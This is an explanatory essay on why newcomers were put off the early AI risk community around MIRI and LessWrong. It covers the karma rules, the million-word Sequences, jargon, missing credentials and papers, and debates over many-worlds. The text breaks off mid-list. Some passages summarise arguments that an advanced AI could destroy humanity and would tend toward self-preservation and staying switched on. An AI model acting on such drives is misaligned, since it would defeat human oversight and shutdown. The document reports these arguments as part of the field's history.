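# Why some newcomers were put off the early AI risk community

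## What a newcomer found between 2000 and 2013

The early AI risk community was a small network of researchers, donors and online writers. From about 2000, they argued that a machine more intelligent than humans could destroy humanity, and that people should start preparing long before anyone knew how to build one. The Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a nonprofit that changed its name to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013, was at the centre of the network. A mailing list, a blog and then a busy forum grew up around it, and people looking for the argument in those years usually ended up on one of the three.

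Some of these visitors were open to the argument but still left. The reasons they gave often had little to do with whether it was sound, such as the amount of reading or the manner of the people who recommended it. The institute's claim, and the places where a newcomer would have encountered it, help explain how this could happen.

### The argument and the institute

Brian Atkins, Sabine Atkins and Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the institute, according to the EA Forum's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute*; the *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* gives the date as 27 July 2000. Yudkowsky was its main theorist, and within a year he had written a book-length treatment of the problem, *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001). In it he assumed that the field of AI aims to create a mind that equals or surpasses the human mind, and asked whether such a mind would be "safe or uncaring,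 helpful or hostile".

The argument starts with the statistician I. J. Good, who proposed in 1965 that machines would one day be smart enough to make themselves smarter. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues, 2010) retold the idea for a general reader. In its account, each improvement lets the machine find and make further improvements, and human intelligence soon falls far behind. Good called this the "intelligence explosion". Other writers preferred "the Singularity", which gave the institute its name.

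The danger comes only from a second claim, about goals. The clearest short version is by a critic, Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who also advised the institute. He summarized the institute's reasoning in an October 2010 essay, and the LessWrong post *Ben Goertzel* (2010) reproduced the summary. In his summary, human values are complex and fragile, and the vast majority of possible minds do not fit those values well enough to keep humans happy, or to keep them around at all. So if someone builds an advanced AI without a design that provably fits human values, it will probably improve itself very fast and probably end up in that majority.

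If an AI quickly becomes more capable than people, nobody will have time to correct its goals afterwards, so the work on its goals has to come first. Yudkowsky called an AI with the right goals from the start "Friendly AI". In practice, the institute's researchers studied how a program could keep rewriting its own source code without losing its overall goal.

Goertzel called the institute's argument the "Scary Idea". His one-sentence summary, which the technology think tank IEET also published, was that anyone who succeeds in building advanced general AI is "highly likely to cause an involuntary end to the human race". He thought the conclusion followed from the premises, but he did not accept the premises. This was an ordinary intellectual disagreement, which a reader could have with the institute without being put off.

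The group behind this claim was tiny. Holden Karnofsky (2011), co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, interviewed the group's staff in February 2011 and published his notes. They list four full-time employees, on salaries from $36,000 to $80,000, plus a handful of fellows who got room and board and in some cases $1,500 a month. The group spent around $500,000 a year and had taken in $500,000 to $700,000 over the previous year, including $250,000 from the investor Peter Thiel. The same year, a LessWrong user with no ties to the institute went through its tax filings in *SIAI* (2011), expecting to find a broad base of small donors, but found that three people had given a total of $323,000 in 2007. Even after several years of growth, the institute's assets would not have covered a year of its spending.

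MIRI also did little technical research for most of this period. Open Philanthropy, a foundation that later became its largest funder, understood the institute to have spent several years mainly on explaining the problem by writing for the public, trying to influence intellectuals, and co-hosting a yearly conference, the Singularity Summit. An organisation that does this kind of work depends heavily on how strangers respond to its explanations.

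### From SL4 to LessWrong

In the early years, newcomers went to SL4, a mailing list on superhuman AI and related subjects. The name is short for "Shock Level Four", the top of a scale Yudkowsky had devised to rate how startling a view of the future is. The *Timeline of the rationality community* dates the first message to 6 February 2000, some months before the institute existed.

LessWrong's *History of Less Wrong* records Yudkowsky's frequent "annoyance, frustration, and disappointment" with people on the SL4 mailing list who could not think in ways he considered obviously rational. He tried and failed to teach them Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability when new evidence comes in. He then mostly stopped posting there to work on the AI problem directly. When he made less progress than he wanted, he decided to teach the reasoning skills he thought the research required until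 there was a culture that could produce researchers without him.

The main way into the AI risk community was LessWrong, a website about rationality. According to a footnote in the *New User's Guide to LessWrong*, which a moderator wrote many years later, one of Yudkowsky's "ulterior motives" in founding the site was that rationality would help people think about AI, at a time when they needed some willingness to entertain weird ideas before the subject seemed worth their attention.

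The teaching began on Overcoming Bias, a group blog that the economist Robin Hanson started in November 2006 about how people fool themselves and how they might do so less. Early contributors included the philosopher Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, later a researcher at the institute. Yudkowsky wrote most of the Sequences there, a set of linked posts totaling over a million words that the later forum treated as shared background. For a long time, a reader could follow the blog as popular psychology and philosophy. Then, for several weeks in November and December 2008, readers who had come for the psychology found Hanson and Yudkowsky debating the intelligence explosion at length.

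Yudkowsky himself thought this had gone too far. LessWrong opened in February 2009, seeded with his old posts and with some of its first users recruited from SL4, and he banned discussion of the Singularity and artificial general intelligence there until the end of April. *Seq Rerun And Say No More of It*, a later summary, says he did this because Overcoming Bias had lately given too much space to the Singularity and too little to rationality. According to LessWrong's *Topic that must not be named*, users began writing of "The Topics that Must Not be Named" and called the Singularity Institute "The Institute that Must Not be Named". The joke suggests that regular users were well aware that the institute and its interest in the Singularity were behind the site.

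A newcomer might not have known how important artificial intelligence was to LessWrong, whose *FAQ* lists it sixth among twelve topics of interest, between psychology and game theory. *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, a serial novel that Yudkowsky began publishing in February 2010, was a much less solemn introduction and brought many readers to the forum. Activity peaked between 2011 and 2013, at over 15,000 page views a day.

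### How karma worked

LessWrong was a blog with threaded comments, and readers could vote every post and comment up or down. The votes on a user's posts and comments added up to a score called karma. The rules below are from *About Less Wrong* (Yudkowsky, 2009), a page that the site's staff revised as the software changed.

| Action | Rule |
|---|---|
| Vote on a comment | Plus or minus 1 point for its writer |
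| Vote on a post in the Discussion area | Plus or minus 1 point |
| Vote on a post in the main area | Plus or minus 10 points |
| Start a thread in Discussion | Needs 2 points |
| Publish in the main area | Needs 20 points |
| Cast downvotes | Up to four times one's own karma |
| Comment at minus 3 or lower | Collapsed by default for most readers |

These numbers affected newcomers most. A user who had earned exactly 20 points from comments could now publish a first article in the main area. If the article got just three more downvotes than upvotes, the user lost 30 points and was left with minus 10, too few to publish in either area or cast a single downvote. An established user with 1,000 points could cast up to 4,000 downvotes.

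The LessWrong FAQ asked voters to consider whether a comment made readers' picture of the world more accurate, rather than whether they agreed with it. It told newcomers that a downvote hopefully meant a reasoning error, poor writing or ignorance of what earlier posts had covered. Someone who repeated a mistake that the Sequences warned against could expect downvotes and a link to the relevant posts. But a vote came without an explanation, so a newcomer at minus 3 had to guess which fault voters had seen, or whether they had simply disliked the conclusion. The FAQ suggested that newcomers mention they were new and ask why they had been downvoted. Yudkowsky's page was blunter, saying that people whose comments kept being downvoted should "take the hint" and either change their approach or find another venue.

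There is a fair case for all this, since unmoderated forums fill up with noise and a score gives a writer at least some feedback. The same FAQ said that thoughtful and informed contrarian posts nearly always did well, and that users would respect someone who admitted a mistake. Still, the first response a newcomer got from the community was quite likely to be a score.

### From the forum to the cause

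Readers carried their opinion of the forum over to the cause, although how politely people discuss AI has no bearing on whether a self-improving machine would keep its goals. Karnofsky's interview shows why a careful person might still do this.

He told the institute's staff that he agreed with many of their most controversial views, including that unfriendly AI was a risk to human existence, but he doubted that their particular work would help. He said he knew little about AI research, so he looked to people who should know more. The famous ones mostly ignored the institute's arguments, and the ones he knew personally mostly disagreed with them. His view of the organisation therefore hinged, he said, on whether it had people with "rare insights, capabilities, and general rationality", and he had not yet seen achievements that would convince him it did.

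Most newcomers were in the same position with less to go on. They could not test the argument by experiment or interview the staff, but they could read LessWrong, a forum about general rationality founded by the institute's best-known thinker. If people who offer to teach clear thinking seem muddled or conceited in a comment thread, a stranger has some reason to trust them less on a harder question. But this was weak evidence about the team, since most of the commenters were not the researchers, and it had no bearing on Good's argument or the difficulty of specifying goals. A reader who dropped the cause because the forum was irritating was relying on that weak evidence.

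### Who left an account

Outsiders who looked at the community and decided not to get involved are the most independent witnesses, but not all of them were put off by it. Karnofsky declined because of the team. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in *The Singularity Is Far*, found nothing wrong with a few people devoting their lives to the subject and thought that what was worth saying about it was "already being said well by others", which left him free to do something else. Goertzel disagreed with the premises. *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)* (Goertzel, 2010) also recalls that he was prompted to write it by "a bunch of adversarial comments" on his blog from people under the institute's influence. Yet he had enjoyed the institute's conferences and said it had been good to him. A reporter for The New Atlantis (2009), a journal of technology and society,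 seems more clearly to have been put off. Covering Yudkowsky's talk on cognitive biases at that year's Singularity Summit, the reporter wrote that "he starts off by talking about how stupid people are", and called one of the examples ridiculous.

Readers who complained but stayed knew the community far better. A mild example is the user who examined the tax filings, decided to donate, and then asked the institute to tell its supporters more often what its researchers were doing. Such readers can describe a deterrent in detail but cannot show that it drove anyone away, since they stayed themselves.

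People leave communities for many reasons, so departures alone don't show that members were put off. Many core members stopped posting on LessWrong around 2013. LessWrong's own history attributes this mostly to other projects and to the growth of an in-person community around San Francisco. It also gives a reason closer to a complaint, which is that prominent writers moved to their own blogs, where they didn't have to ask whether a piece was "within the bounds of Less Wrong".

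The record is missing the newcomers who matter most here, those who read two pages, disliked them and left without writing about it. LessWrong's own surveys reached only people who were still reading the site. Most surviving complaints were posted on LessWrong, where a new user with no karma could not start a thread. The record is therefore skewed towards the grievances of people patient enough to register, learn the conventions and argue. It probably overrepresents votes and quarrels compared with whatever sends a stranger away in the first five minutes.

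## Long texts and private vocabulary

In LessWrong's early years, regular users often told newcomers who wrote weak comments to come back after reading the Sequences. Most newcomers probably didn't know how much reading this was, since it sounds like an ordinary request to do some background reading.

### A million words

The Sequences run to a million words, not counting the comments, and would take about 67 hours to read at 250 words a minute. The median respondent to LessWrong's second reader survey spent 15 minutes a day on the site, according to *2011 Survey Results*. At that pace, the Sequences would take nearly nine months, even for someone who read nothing else on the forum. These figures are probably low, because the posts cover quantum theory and metaethics (the study of what moral claims mean), which few people read at full speed. One user pointed out that the Sequences were longer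 than two copies of *The Lord of the Rings*, and thought it unrealistic to expect every new reader to get through that much philosophy first.

It was hard to pick out only the parts one wanted to read, because many of the posts relied on earlier ones in the same sequence, and some relied on other sequences. The posts also linked to each other constantly. Users complained of "tab explosions", in which a reader opens one article, follows its links and ends up with a row of half-read pages. One new member felt compelled to read every post they had clicked on, and said this could lead to burnout. Other people liked wandering from link to link, and at least one started at the beginning and found that it worked pretty well.

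The index was also a problem because it grouped the posts under categories. Visitors saw a manageable list of topics and learned how many articles each one held only after clicking.

### Why one newcomer stopped reading

The most detailed account of these obstacles comes from a new LessWrong user. Another user had asked whether the newcomer had read the Sequences and, if not, what might encourage people to read them. The newcomer had read some of them "and then wandered off", and gave several reasons for stopping.

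The minimum suggested reading was "deceptively long" because the index concealed its size, which was likely to make new readers feel cheated. Many of the titles were more witty than informative, and few of the introductions made clear what a sequence was about or who needed to read it. Even the interesting posts were longer than the newcomer needed. On Bayes' theorem, for instance, the newcomer needed only a worked problem, the name of the rule and an explanation of how people use the term in ordinary prose. The introduction was very long and still left the newcomer unsure about the ordinary usage.

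Someone objected that skipping the Sequences for the newer posts was like dropping a mechanics textbook to read a popular science magazine. The newcomer answered that the Sequences required prior interest more than prior knowledge, and suited people who had already been thinking about these subjects. Telling anyone else to read them first, the newcomer said, was like telling them to study music theory before they had ever heard music. The live discussion on the forum had made the newcomer curious about rationality in the first place, and the rule, taken literally, meant finishing the Sequences before reading that discussion.

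The newcomer added that none of these faults mattered nearly as much as the amount of material. It was hard to justify spending that much time "before being allowed to discuss the ideas with human beings". The newcomer enjoyed the site and went on reading bits and pieces, so the account shows how even an interested person could give up on the core texts. A less interested person would presumably have given up on the forum as well.

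### Decoding a sentence

The exchange had begun with the newcomer's complaint that reading one LessWrong post was like reading a foreign language after learning only its 200 most common words. Such a reader understands 95% of the text but misses the point, which is in the other 5%.

For example, a supporter of the Singularity Institute wrote in a 2010 comment thread that "UFAI is likely the default state for AGI". AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, a machine that can handle the full range of problems that people can, unlike a program that only plays chess. UFAI is unfriendly AI, the opposite of Yudkowsky's Friendly AI. The sentence means that if someone builds an AGI without taking special care over its goals, those goals will probably be bad for people.

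A newcomer could look up the abbreviations, but the word "unfriendly" was more likely to mislead, because every English speaker already knows it. It usually means hostile, but on LessWrong it covered any advanced AI whose goals were not good for humanity, including one with no feelings about people at all. A visitor who read it as "hostile" would conclude that the community expected computers to turn against their makers, as in a film, and would think less of its members for a claim they were not making. The same supporter had just explained the idea much better by saying that randomly chosen matter is more likely to form useless clumps than a shiny new laptop.

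Jargon is useful among specialists. *Ten simple rules for scientists engaging in science communication* describes it as shorthand for complex ideas between experts, and adds that thoughtful use can even draw outsiders in by initiating them into the "club". It caused trouble on LessWrong because experts talked to each other on the same pages that introduced the public to the subject.

### Why a glossary might not have been enough

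As a remedy, the newcomer proposed a single introductory page with links to definitions. Hillary Shulman, a communication researcher at Ohio State University, and three colleagues later tested how much definitions help. They asked 650 American adults to read short paragraphs about self-driving cars, surgical robots and the 3D printing of living tissue. About half of the participants got versions with ten technical terms in each paragraph. In an example from Ohio State University's *The use of jargon kills people's interest in science, politics* (2020), a surgical robot works through "motion scaling and tremor reduction" in the technical version, while in the other, its programming makes its movements more precise and less shaky. Some participants could hold the mouse over a technical term to see the plain wording.

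In *Jargon as a barrier to effective science communication*, Bullock, Colón Amill and colleagues (2019) reported that people rated paragraphs with jargon 4.57 out of 7 on average for ease of reading, and those without it 5.27, a fairly large gap for a change of wording. Defining the jargon made no measurable difference. People who found the paragraphs harder to read also argued back more, thought the technologies riskier and supported them less. A second paper on the same experiment, *The Effects of Jargon on Processing Fluency, Self-Perceptions, and Scientific Engagement* (2020), found that jargon made readers identify less with the science community, which in turn reduced their interest and their sense of having understood. Shulman's explanation was that difficult words are "a signal that tells people that they don't belong".

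The experiment has limits, most of them noted in the paper. The participants were not a representative sample, nobody measured what they understood, and the design cannot prove that the difficulty caused the resistance. Participants who wanted a definition also had to retrieve it themselves. And reading three sentences about robots is very different from reading a million words about rationality.

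A reader's motivation seems to matter too. Shulman and Bullock (2020), in *Don’t dumb it down*, compared jargon in messages about COVID-19, flood risk and federal emergency policy. *Health authorities’ health risk communication with the public during pandemics*, a review, reports that jargon did not make the COVID-19 text harder to process, and suggests that people put in more effort when the danger is urgent. If so, someone who already believed that humanity was in danger would put up with "UFAI", but a newcomer still deciding whether to believe it would have less reason to make the effort. The LessWrong newcomer had said something similar about prior interest.

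Plain language may also affect what readers think of the writer. In *Jargon avoidance in the public communication of science*, an online study of 1,192 people, participants rated authors who avoided jargon as having more integrity and goodwill.

### Claims that supported one another

A reader could get past the length and the vocabulary and still be unable to check the conclusions. XiXiDu, a German-speaking LessWrong user, made this complaint about the Singularity Institute (SIAI) in *Should I believe what the SIAI claims?* (2010). XiXiDu could follow much of the reasoning on the site but could not judge how far to believe it. The institute's estimates seemed to reinforce each other in a complicated framework, which XiXiDu described with the German expression "a castle in the air". Claims can be consistent and still be fiction, and XiXiDu did not have the education to tell whether these were.

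XiXiDu's example was the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, which holds that every possible outcome of a quantum event happens in some branch of reality. Yudkowsky had defended it at length in the Sequences. XiXiDu accepted that it might be the only sensible interpretation, but doubted that anyone should base further estimates on a conclusion that had no evidence of its own. XiXiDu thought the forum was treating superhuman AI in the same way.

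Yudkowsky replied point by point, and much of his reply was a reading list. It included his 2008 debate with Robin Hanson, Eric Drexler's book *Nanosystems* and the posts on quantum mechanics, which he said would show that the supposed castle was "nailed down with shocking solidity". He was busy preparing for the Singularity Summit and asked other users to find the links. He wrote that XiXiDu's discomfort was a sense of "inferential distance", his term for the number of steps of background a listener lacks, and that it would not go away until XiXiDu had read through all the arguments.

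XiXiDu was asking what reason an outsider had to trust the framework in the first place, and the reply was to study it further. That is a fair answer for someone who has already decided to study the question. XiXiDu had also tried to interest academics in LessWrong's "inscrutable archives". By XiXiDu's account, they skimmed the site, found sound argument but no references, and said that mere argument was not enough to support such strong claims. This evidence is second-hand, but it concerns people who looked and left. XiXiDu stayed, was already donating to the institute, and was still keeping a list of critical posts two years later.

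One participant in a related discussion asked whether the case was a chain of reasoning, in which every step has to hold. Ten independent steps that are each 90% likely to be right give a conclusion only about 35% likely to be right. If the case was more like a web, which survives the loss of a few strands, lay readers needed references to particular posts, not an instruction to read everything. Yudkowsky answered that the positive arguments were simple and that the length came from defeating objections. He then gave several of the positive arguments in a sentence each. The case for fast AI, for example, was that most possible artificial minds would not happen to run at human speed, and that the slow ones would drop out of consideration. A reader called this "quite helpful" and realized they had wanted an executive summary all along. So at least some of the argument could be put very briefly,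 though a visitor had to be fairly persistent to get the short version.

### The case for reading first

In 2011 a LessWrong user tried to settle whether newcomers should have to read the Sequences. The user's post listed three drawbacks: the Sequences were long, the posts depended on each other, and some of the ideas were controversial. On the third, the user wrote that a reader might prefer a balanced overview to a long argument for one side, and that some people were already uneasy that LessWrong might be a cult.

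The post set several benefits against these drawbacks. Some readers found the material useful in their own lives. A discussion of uploading (copying a human mind into a computer) would not get far if the participants kept stopping to explain why they thought consciousness was physical. A shared vocabulary also saved a great deal of time. Someone who had read the post on making beliefs "pay rent", meaning that a belief should lead its holder to expect specific things, could spot an argument that was only about the meaning of a word and stop it early.

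One commenter noticed that the burden of the reading fell mostly on the individual, while many of the benefits went to the community. The regulars who recommended the reading had already done it, and each new person who did the same made their conversations better. The commenter was content with that and thought it was not a bad thing if the requirement discouraged some contributors, which is the simplest form of the filtering argument.

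Inferential distance is a stronger defence, because it concerns the newcomer's own understanding. If a conclusion rests on ten unfamiliar steps, a person who hears only the conclusion will think it absurd, however good the steps are. One user challenged critics to write a bullet-point summary of each sequence and see whether an outsider would be tempted to dismiss it out of hand. Another user responded by summarising the argument about AI in eight lines, which do sound rather mad to someone new to the subject. The summary ends with the claim that the machine it describes was coming soon and that people had better hurry.

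A similar idea exists outside LessWrong. *Automatic jargon identifier for scientists engaging with the public* describes the "curse of knowledge", the difficulty people have in remembering that they once did not know something. This is a reason for writers to supply the missing steps, but it doesn't show that those steps require a million words. A participant in the discussion of summaries reported getting better responses from explaining a LessWrong article in a few paragraphs than from sending people the link. This user thought that bridging the gap in knowledge did take a lot, though not "quite that much". This is one person's experience of trying shorter explanations.

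### How much people had read

The 2011 post included an informal poll. Ten people said they had read the Sequences while lurking on LessWrong, three after opening an account, and eight while Yudkowsky's posts were still appearing on Overcoming Bias. Nobody chose the option for not having read them, although the author had added it late and in a different part of the page. The author took this to mean that most of what appeared on LessWrong came from people who had read the Sequences.

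The survey results are very different. For 2012, the table combines the two answers for people who had never looked at the Sequences, including 99 who had not known the Sequences existed.

| Amount read | 2011 | 2012 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 89 (8.2%) | 122 (10.3%) |
| A quick glance (2011) or under a quarter (2012) | 234 (21.5%) | 227 (19.2%) |
| About a quarter | 170 (15.6%) | 145 (12.3%) |
| About half | 169 (15.5%) | 164 (13.9%) |
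| About three quarters | 167 (15.3%) | 203 (17.2%) |
| Nearly all | 253 (23.2%) | 306 (25.9%) |
| No answer | 8 (0.7%) | 16 (1.4%) |

Two of these percentages differ from the published ones. *2011 Survey Results* gives 32.5% for people who had taken only a quick glance, but 234 out of 1,090 respondents is 21.5%, and the higher figure would bring the column's total to about 110%. The 2012 results give 24.9% for those who had read nearly everything, but 306 out of 1,183 is 25.9%.

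In both years, only about a quarter of respondents had read everything regulars used to tell newcomers to read, and more than four in ten had read a quarter or less. A newcomer who left because the reading seemed compulsory was put off by a standard that most of the site's readers did not meet. Some of those who did meet it had never faced the full archive at once. In 2011, 302 respondents had been around since the Overcoming Bias days, when Yudkowsky was publishing roughly a post a day, and following a daily blog is much easier than starting on a finished archive.

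These figures must understate the obstacle, since the surveys missed anyone who had already given up on the site. Casual readers also came and went quickly. In 2012 about three quarters of lurkers had not taken the previous year's survey, compared with about a quarter of those who had posted in the main area. Some of these lurkers were new and others had skipped the earlier survey, so the gap does not measure how many people gave up. Still, the surveys were most likely to miss the readers with the weakest ties to the site.

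### Attempts at repair

LessWrong users knew about the problem and tried to fix it. They recommended reading orders, usually starting with the core sequences and then the one about words. Some wrote summaries, and one began to retell the material in a new form.

The newcomer who had asked for an introductory page also offered to help build it, and wondered whether to propose it in a separate post. A more experienced user advised against this, because suggestions for improving the site tended to produce long, approving discussions and no work, and the people who ran it had other things to do. Another user then withdrew their vote for a post. The newcomer did not want to lose karma by getting the etiquette wrong, and considered putting something on the wiki instead. Someone also pointed out that the people who need an introduction usually can't write it.

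In 2015 MIRI published the Sequences as a book, *Rationality: From AI to Zombies*, which gave readers a fixed order and a definite end but was still very long. In the preface, Yudkowsky discussed faults he had come to see in the work.

The length of the Sequences was still putting people off more than a decade after Yudkowsky finished them. *PSA*, a LessWrong post from that time, describes conversations with fairly new users who vaguely meant to read them but were "blocked on the size of the project". These users assumed that the posts only worked in order. The writer polled eight people who had read the Sequences, including the writer, and seven said that the posts worked out of order, though two of the seven thought it might be better to read any single sequence from the start. The eighth thought this was necessary, but did not mind which sequence came first. The post then suggested three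 articles to begin with. This was sensible advice that could have helped newcomers in 2010, although people who have finished the Sequences are not the best judges of how a post reads to a newcomer.

### What AI researchers knew in 2025

Much later, a survey of AI experts gave some idea of how far the vocabulary had spread. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, asked 111 of them, mostly academics, how well they knew four terms from AI safety. The shares who had never heard of a term, or had only heard of it, were:

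- 33% for the alignment problem, the challenge of making AI systems reliably pursue human values;
- 58% for scalable oversight, meaning ways to supervise systems more capable than people;
- 63% for instrumental convergence, the tendency of agents with very different goals to pursue the same subgoals, such as staying switched on;
- 77% for coherent extrapolated volition, the proposal that an AI should do what humanity would want if it were wiser and better informed.

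The last of these, which Yudkowsky coined in the Singularity Institute's early years, was the least familiar of the four. According to the survey's abstract, only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, but that figure counts only those who knew it well or fairly well. Specialists are also unfamiliar with plenty of terms in their own subject. In the same survey, 41% barely knew Markov random fields, a standard tool of machine learning.

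Experts who knew the safety terms tended to worry more. Of those familiar with scalable oversight, 15% agreed that people can always just turn off an AI that behaves badly, compared with 41% of the rest. Field suggests that some scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with it, which is roughly what Yudkowsky had told XiXiDu. The causation could equally run the other way, since people who are already worried have more reason to learn the terms, and about a tenth of the sample worked in AI safety. In LessWrong's own figures, a user found in 2011 that respondents with more karma, more reading and more time on the site more often named unfriendly AI as the most likely catastrophe. This too has two possible explanations, that the reading persuaded them or that people who weren't persuaded stopped reading.

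Field also gave each participant a short passage to read, usually a warning about advanced technology, and measured their opinions before and after. The changes were too small to be conclusive in a sample of this size, so brevity alone may not have won many people over either. Still, 51% of the experts agreed that sufficiently advanced AI will develop drives towards self-preservation and control. This is close to what "instrumental convergence" means, though most of them hardly knew the term.

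## Academic credentials and publication

The academics whom XiXiDu approached wanted references as well as arguments, and other readers with scientific training had related complaints. Yudkowsky, the community's leading author, had no degree. The Singularity Institute published little in academic journals, and several of the community's best-known texts were disparaging about academics. Critics tended to treat these complaints as one, although some would have been much easier to address than others. Writing more politely about academics would have taken almost no effort, but a few papers would have taken the staff months and a degree would have taken Yudkowsky years.

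### The signs of a crank

Like Karnofsky, most people who can't check a surprising claim look at who is behind it. Yudkowsky described this habit fairly in his 2007 post *Argument Screens Off Authority*. In his example, a famous geologist and a fourteen-year-old delinquent each make a counterintuitive statement about rocks without explaining it. The listener thinks the geologist is 90% likely to be right and the boy 10%, which is sensible when there is nothing else to go on.

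Outsiders judge a new theory partly by peer review, citations and endorsements from people with a reputation to lose. These are hard to get for someone who can't do the work, though they don't prove a theory right. Cranks usually have none of them, and often announce that a whole field is mistaken. A stranger who came across LessWrong in 2010 found an author with no degree and few papers who confidently claimed that most physicists were wrong about quantum mechanics. This looked like the work of a crank, whether or not the arguments were any good.

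In January 2012 Luke Muehlhauser, by then the institute's executive director, asked LessWrong users why people found it arrogant. His post, *The Singularity Institute's Arrogance Problem*, drew 307 comments, many of them about publishing. A commenter who had been through graduate school in physics wrote that a lack of modesty, real or false, was a sign of a crank. The commenter said that Stephen Hawking did not refer to "Hawking radiation", and that any worthwhile paper not written by Einstein began with a thorough review of earlier work.

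Another commenter said journal papers would help the institute more than the Sequences and the Harry Potter novel it was proud of, because papers raised an author's standing even with people who never opened them, while the other writing impressed only people who had read it. Someone else noticed that the staff looked to be in their early thirties and the visiting fellows in their twenties, and advised the institute to recruit a few established people over forty, since anyone who heard that it was working on humanity's most important problem would look for such people.

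Outsiders could be much harsher. When one LessWrong user wrote to several of them about the institute's claims, the first to reply dismissed Yudkowsky as a "high school dropout" and said that none of the real AI experts were alarmed.

Not everyone found Yudkowsky's lack of formal education off-putting. In his introduction to an interview, *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*, the science journalist John Horgan wrote that Yudkowsky's work gave off "the arrogance of the autodidact", but called this part of his charm. Horgan still thought Yudkowsky's beliefs preposterous. He also admitted that an earlier interview, in 2008, had gone badly because he had assumed that Yudkowsky was a disciple of the futurist Ray Kurzweil.

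### The missing degree

Yudkowsky answered the complaint about his education in *Is That Your True Rejection?*, published in December 2008. He wrote that people who rejected his ideas about superintelligence often gave his lack of a PhD as the reason. He thought this was seldom the real cause. In his view, they had rejected the idea at once because it reminded them of science fiction or an end-of-the-world cult. They looked for a reason only when someone asked for one, and the missing PhD was a respectable choice.

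Yudkowsky doubted that his lack of a PhD was the real reason people dismissed his work on AI. He had no PhD when he wrote about human rationality either, and nobody objected then. If he did get one, he expected the same people to tell him to come back when he was well known and had tenure at a major university. He guessed that credentials alone start to outweigh a stranger's first impression only at about the level of a Nobel laureate. His example was Eric Drexler, who proposed building machines atom by atom. Critics told Drexler to supply technical details or get a PhD. He spent six years doing both, and as far as Yudkowsky had heard, the critics did not change their minds.

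In the post, Yudkowsky conceded that there are good reasons to get a PhD, and said that both sides of a disagreement should ask themselves whether they are giving their true reasons. He also warned that publicly psychoanalysing an opponent tends to ruin the conversation.

Yudkowsky's first argument is weaker than it looks, because it is reasonable to ask for more from someone who makes a stranger claim. Readers can test advice about clear thinking for themselves, but not a forecast about superintelligence. The Drexler story is a single case, told from memory. Still, the prediction that critics would move on to another objection is plausible, and anyone advising him to spend years on a degree should have taken it seriously.

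The original post ended with an offer, which a later edition left out but *[SEQ RERUN] Is That Your True Rejection?* preserves. Yudkowsky had worked out a theory of "Newcomblike" problems, in which someone has predicted a person's choice before the person makes it. He said he would do a PhD in analytic philosophy if a professor would let him simply write up the theory as a thesis and defend it. One reader replied that Yudkowsky would never get a doctorate that way. The reader said that, in the sciences at least, students start with a question they can't yet answer, then collect data and build and test models, and that those three or four years of work are the point of the degree. The offer may have sounded like a slight to someone who had been through a doctorate.

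### The missing papers

Several commenters in the 2012 thread cared more about papers than degrees. The physics-trained commenter said that since Yudkowsky claimed to be doing mathematics, he should post at least a couple of properly referenced papers a year on a public preprint server and submit them to conferences or journals. Another recalled the institute saying it had enough material on decision theory for 30 or 40 papers, and complained that such boasts had gone on for years without results. A third accepted that publishing might be largely a wasteful ritual, but said that thousands of people had managed it and that a group of experts in rationality ought to find it easy.

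The best example in the thread was Greg Egan, a science fiction writer who had written a paper on quantum gravity with the mathematical physicist John Baez. Baez credited him with finding the approximation that made the paper's central calculation possible. The commenter who brought this up thought academics should be saying such things about Yudkowsky, if they were true of him, and wondered how a novelist had earned such praise first. Egan's case shows that someone outside academia could win academics' respect through the work itself, so Yudkowsky's lack of a degree did not explain the lack of papers.

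Another commenter doubted that anyone calling for papers would act differently if the papers appeared, which is Yudkowsky's argument about true rejections. A long-standing donor disagreed, saying the shortage of publications was one of the main reasons they had occasionally wondered whether to keep giving. The donor thought the lack of publications was probably the true objection for many people, since some output is a very basic thing to ask of an organisation.

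Muehlhauser largely agreed that the institute had not argued its case well. After reading a draft of Karnofsky's 2012 critique, *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, he said its complaints were either correct or ones the institute had not yet answered "in clear argumentative writing".

### Science or Bayes

The texts that seemed to attack science came from a series of posts on quantum mechanics. In *The Dilemma* (2008), Yudkowsky compared two accounts of what happens when someone measures a particle. In the standard "Copenhagen" account, the particle's wavefunction, which describes all its possible states, collapses to a single outcome. In the many-worlds account, it never collapses, so every outcome happens. The two accounts make the same predictions for nearly all practical purposes, so experiments have not decided between them.

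Yudkowsky argued for many-worlds on grounds of simplicity. If two theories fit the evidence equally well, Bayes' theorem leaves their relative probability unchanged, so whichever started out more probable remains so. An idealised method called Solomonoff induction sets the starting probabilities by the length of the shortest computer program that generates each theory's predictions. Each extra bit halves the starting probability, so a theory whose program is 10 bits shorter starts out 1,024 times as probable. Yudkowsky maintained that many-worlds has the shorter program because it uses the same equations without an added rule for collapse.

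He then argued that physicists who rejected many-worlds were following the ideal of science, which he wrote with a capital S, rather than being bad scientists. Under that ideal, people keep the established theory until a rival makes a new prediction and passes the test. He argued that, by Bayes' theorem, the physicists should switch. He wanted to make readers choose between "rejecting the scientific method, or embracing insanity".

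Taken alone, that sentence sounds like an attack on science. The rest of the post is more careful and explains why the rule about predictions exists. People who trust their own armchair reasoning drift into fantasy, and without the rule anyone could add angels to a theory because angels seemed more elegant. Yudkowsky did not think that teaching scientists about Solomonoff induction would remove this danger.

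In a follow-up post he defended science more strongly. He argued that science is designed on the assumption that individual researchers are stubborn and biased, and still produces reliable knowledge by rewarding those who risk a prediction and turn out to be right. Overriding its conclusions with one's own calculation, he wrote, was "not a trivial step". But he ended by asking readers whether they were going to believe in "collapse" fairies after all, or thought they were smarter than that.

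Under the post, he explained why he cared about untestable questions. Science seldom goes wrong on questions that are easy to test, he said, but some questions that are hard to test now, such as the danger from superhuman AI, have extremely important consequences. He had chosen quantum physics to practice on because he considered the case mathematically clear-cut.

Many readers did not think it was clear-cut. They raised several objections in the comments on the two posts:

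- Simplicity has always counted in science. One commenter had learned that Copernicus's system at first explained the data no better than Ptolemy's, and that its attraction was its simplicity.
- Three physicists whom one commenter called the most radical Bayesians he or she knew (Caves, Fuchs and Schack) all rejected many-worlds.
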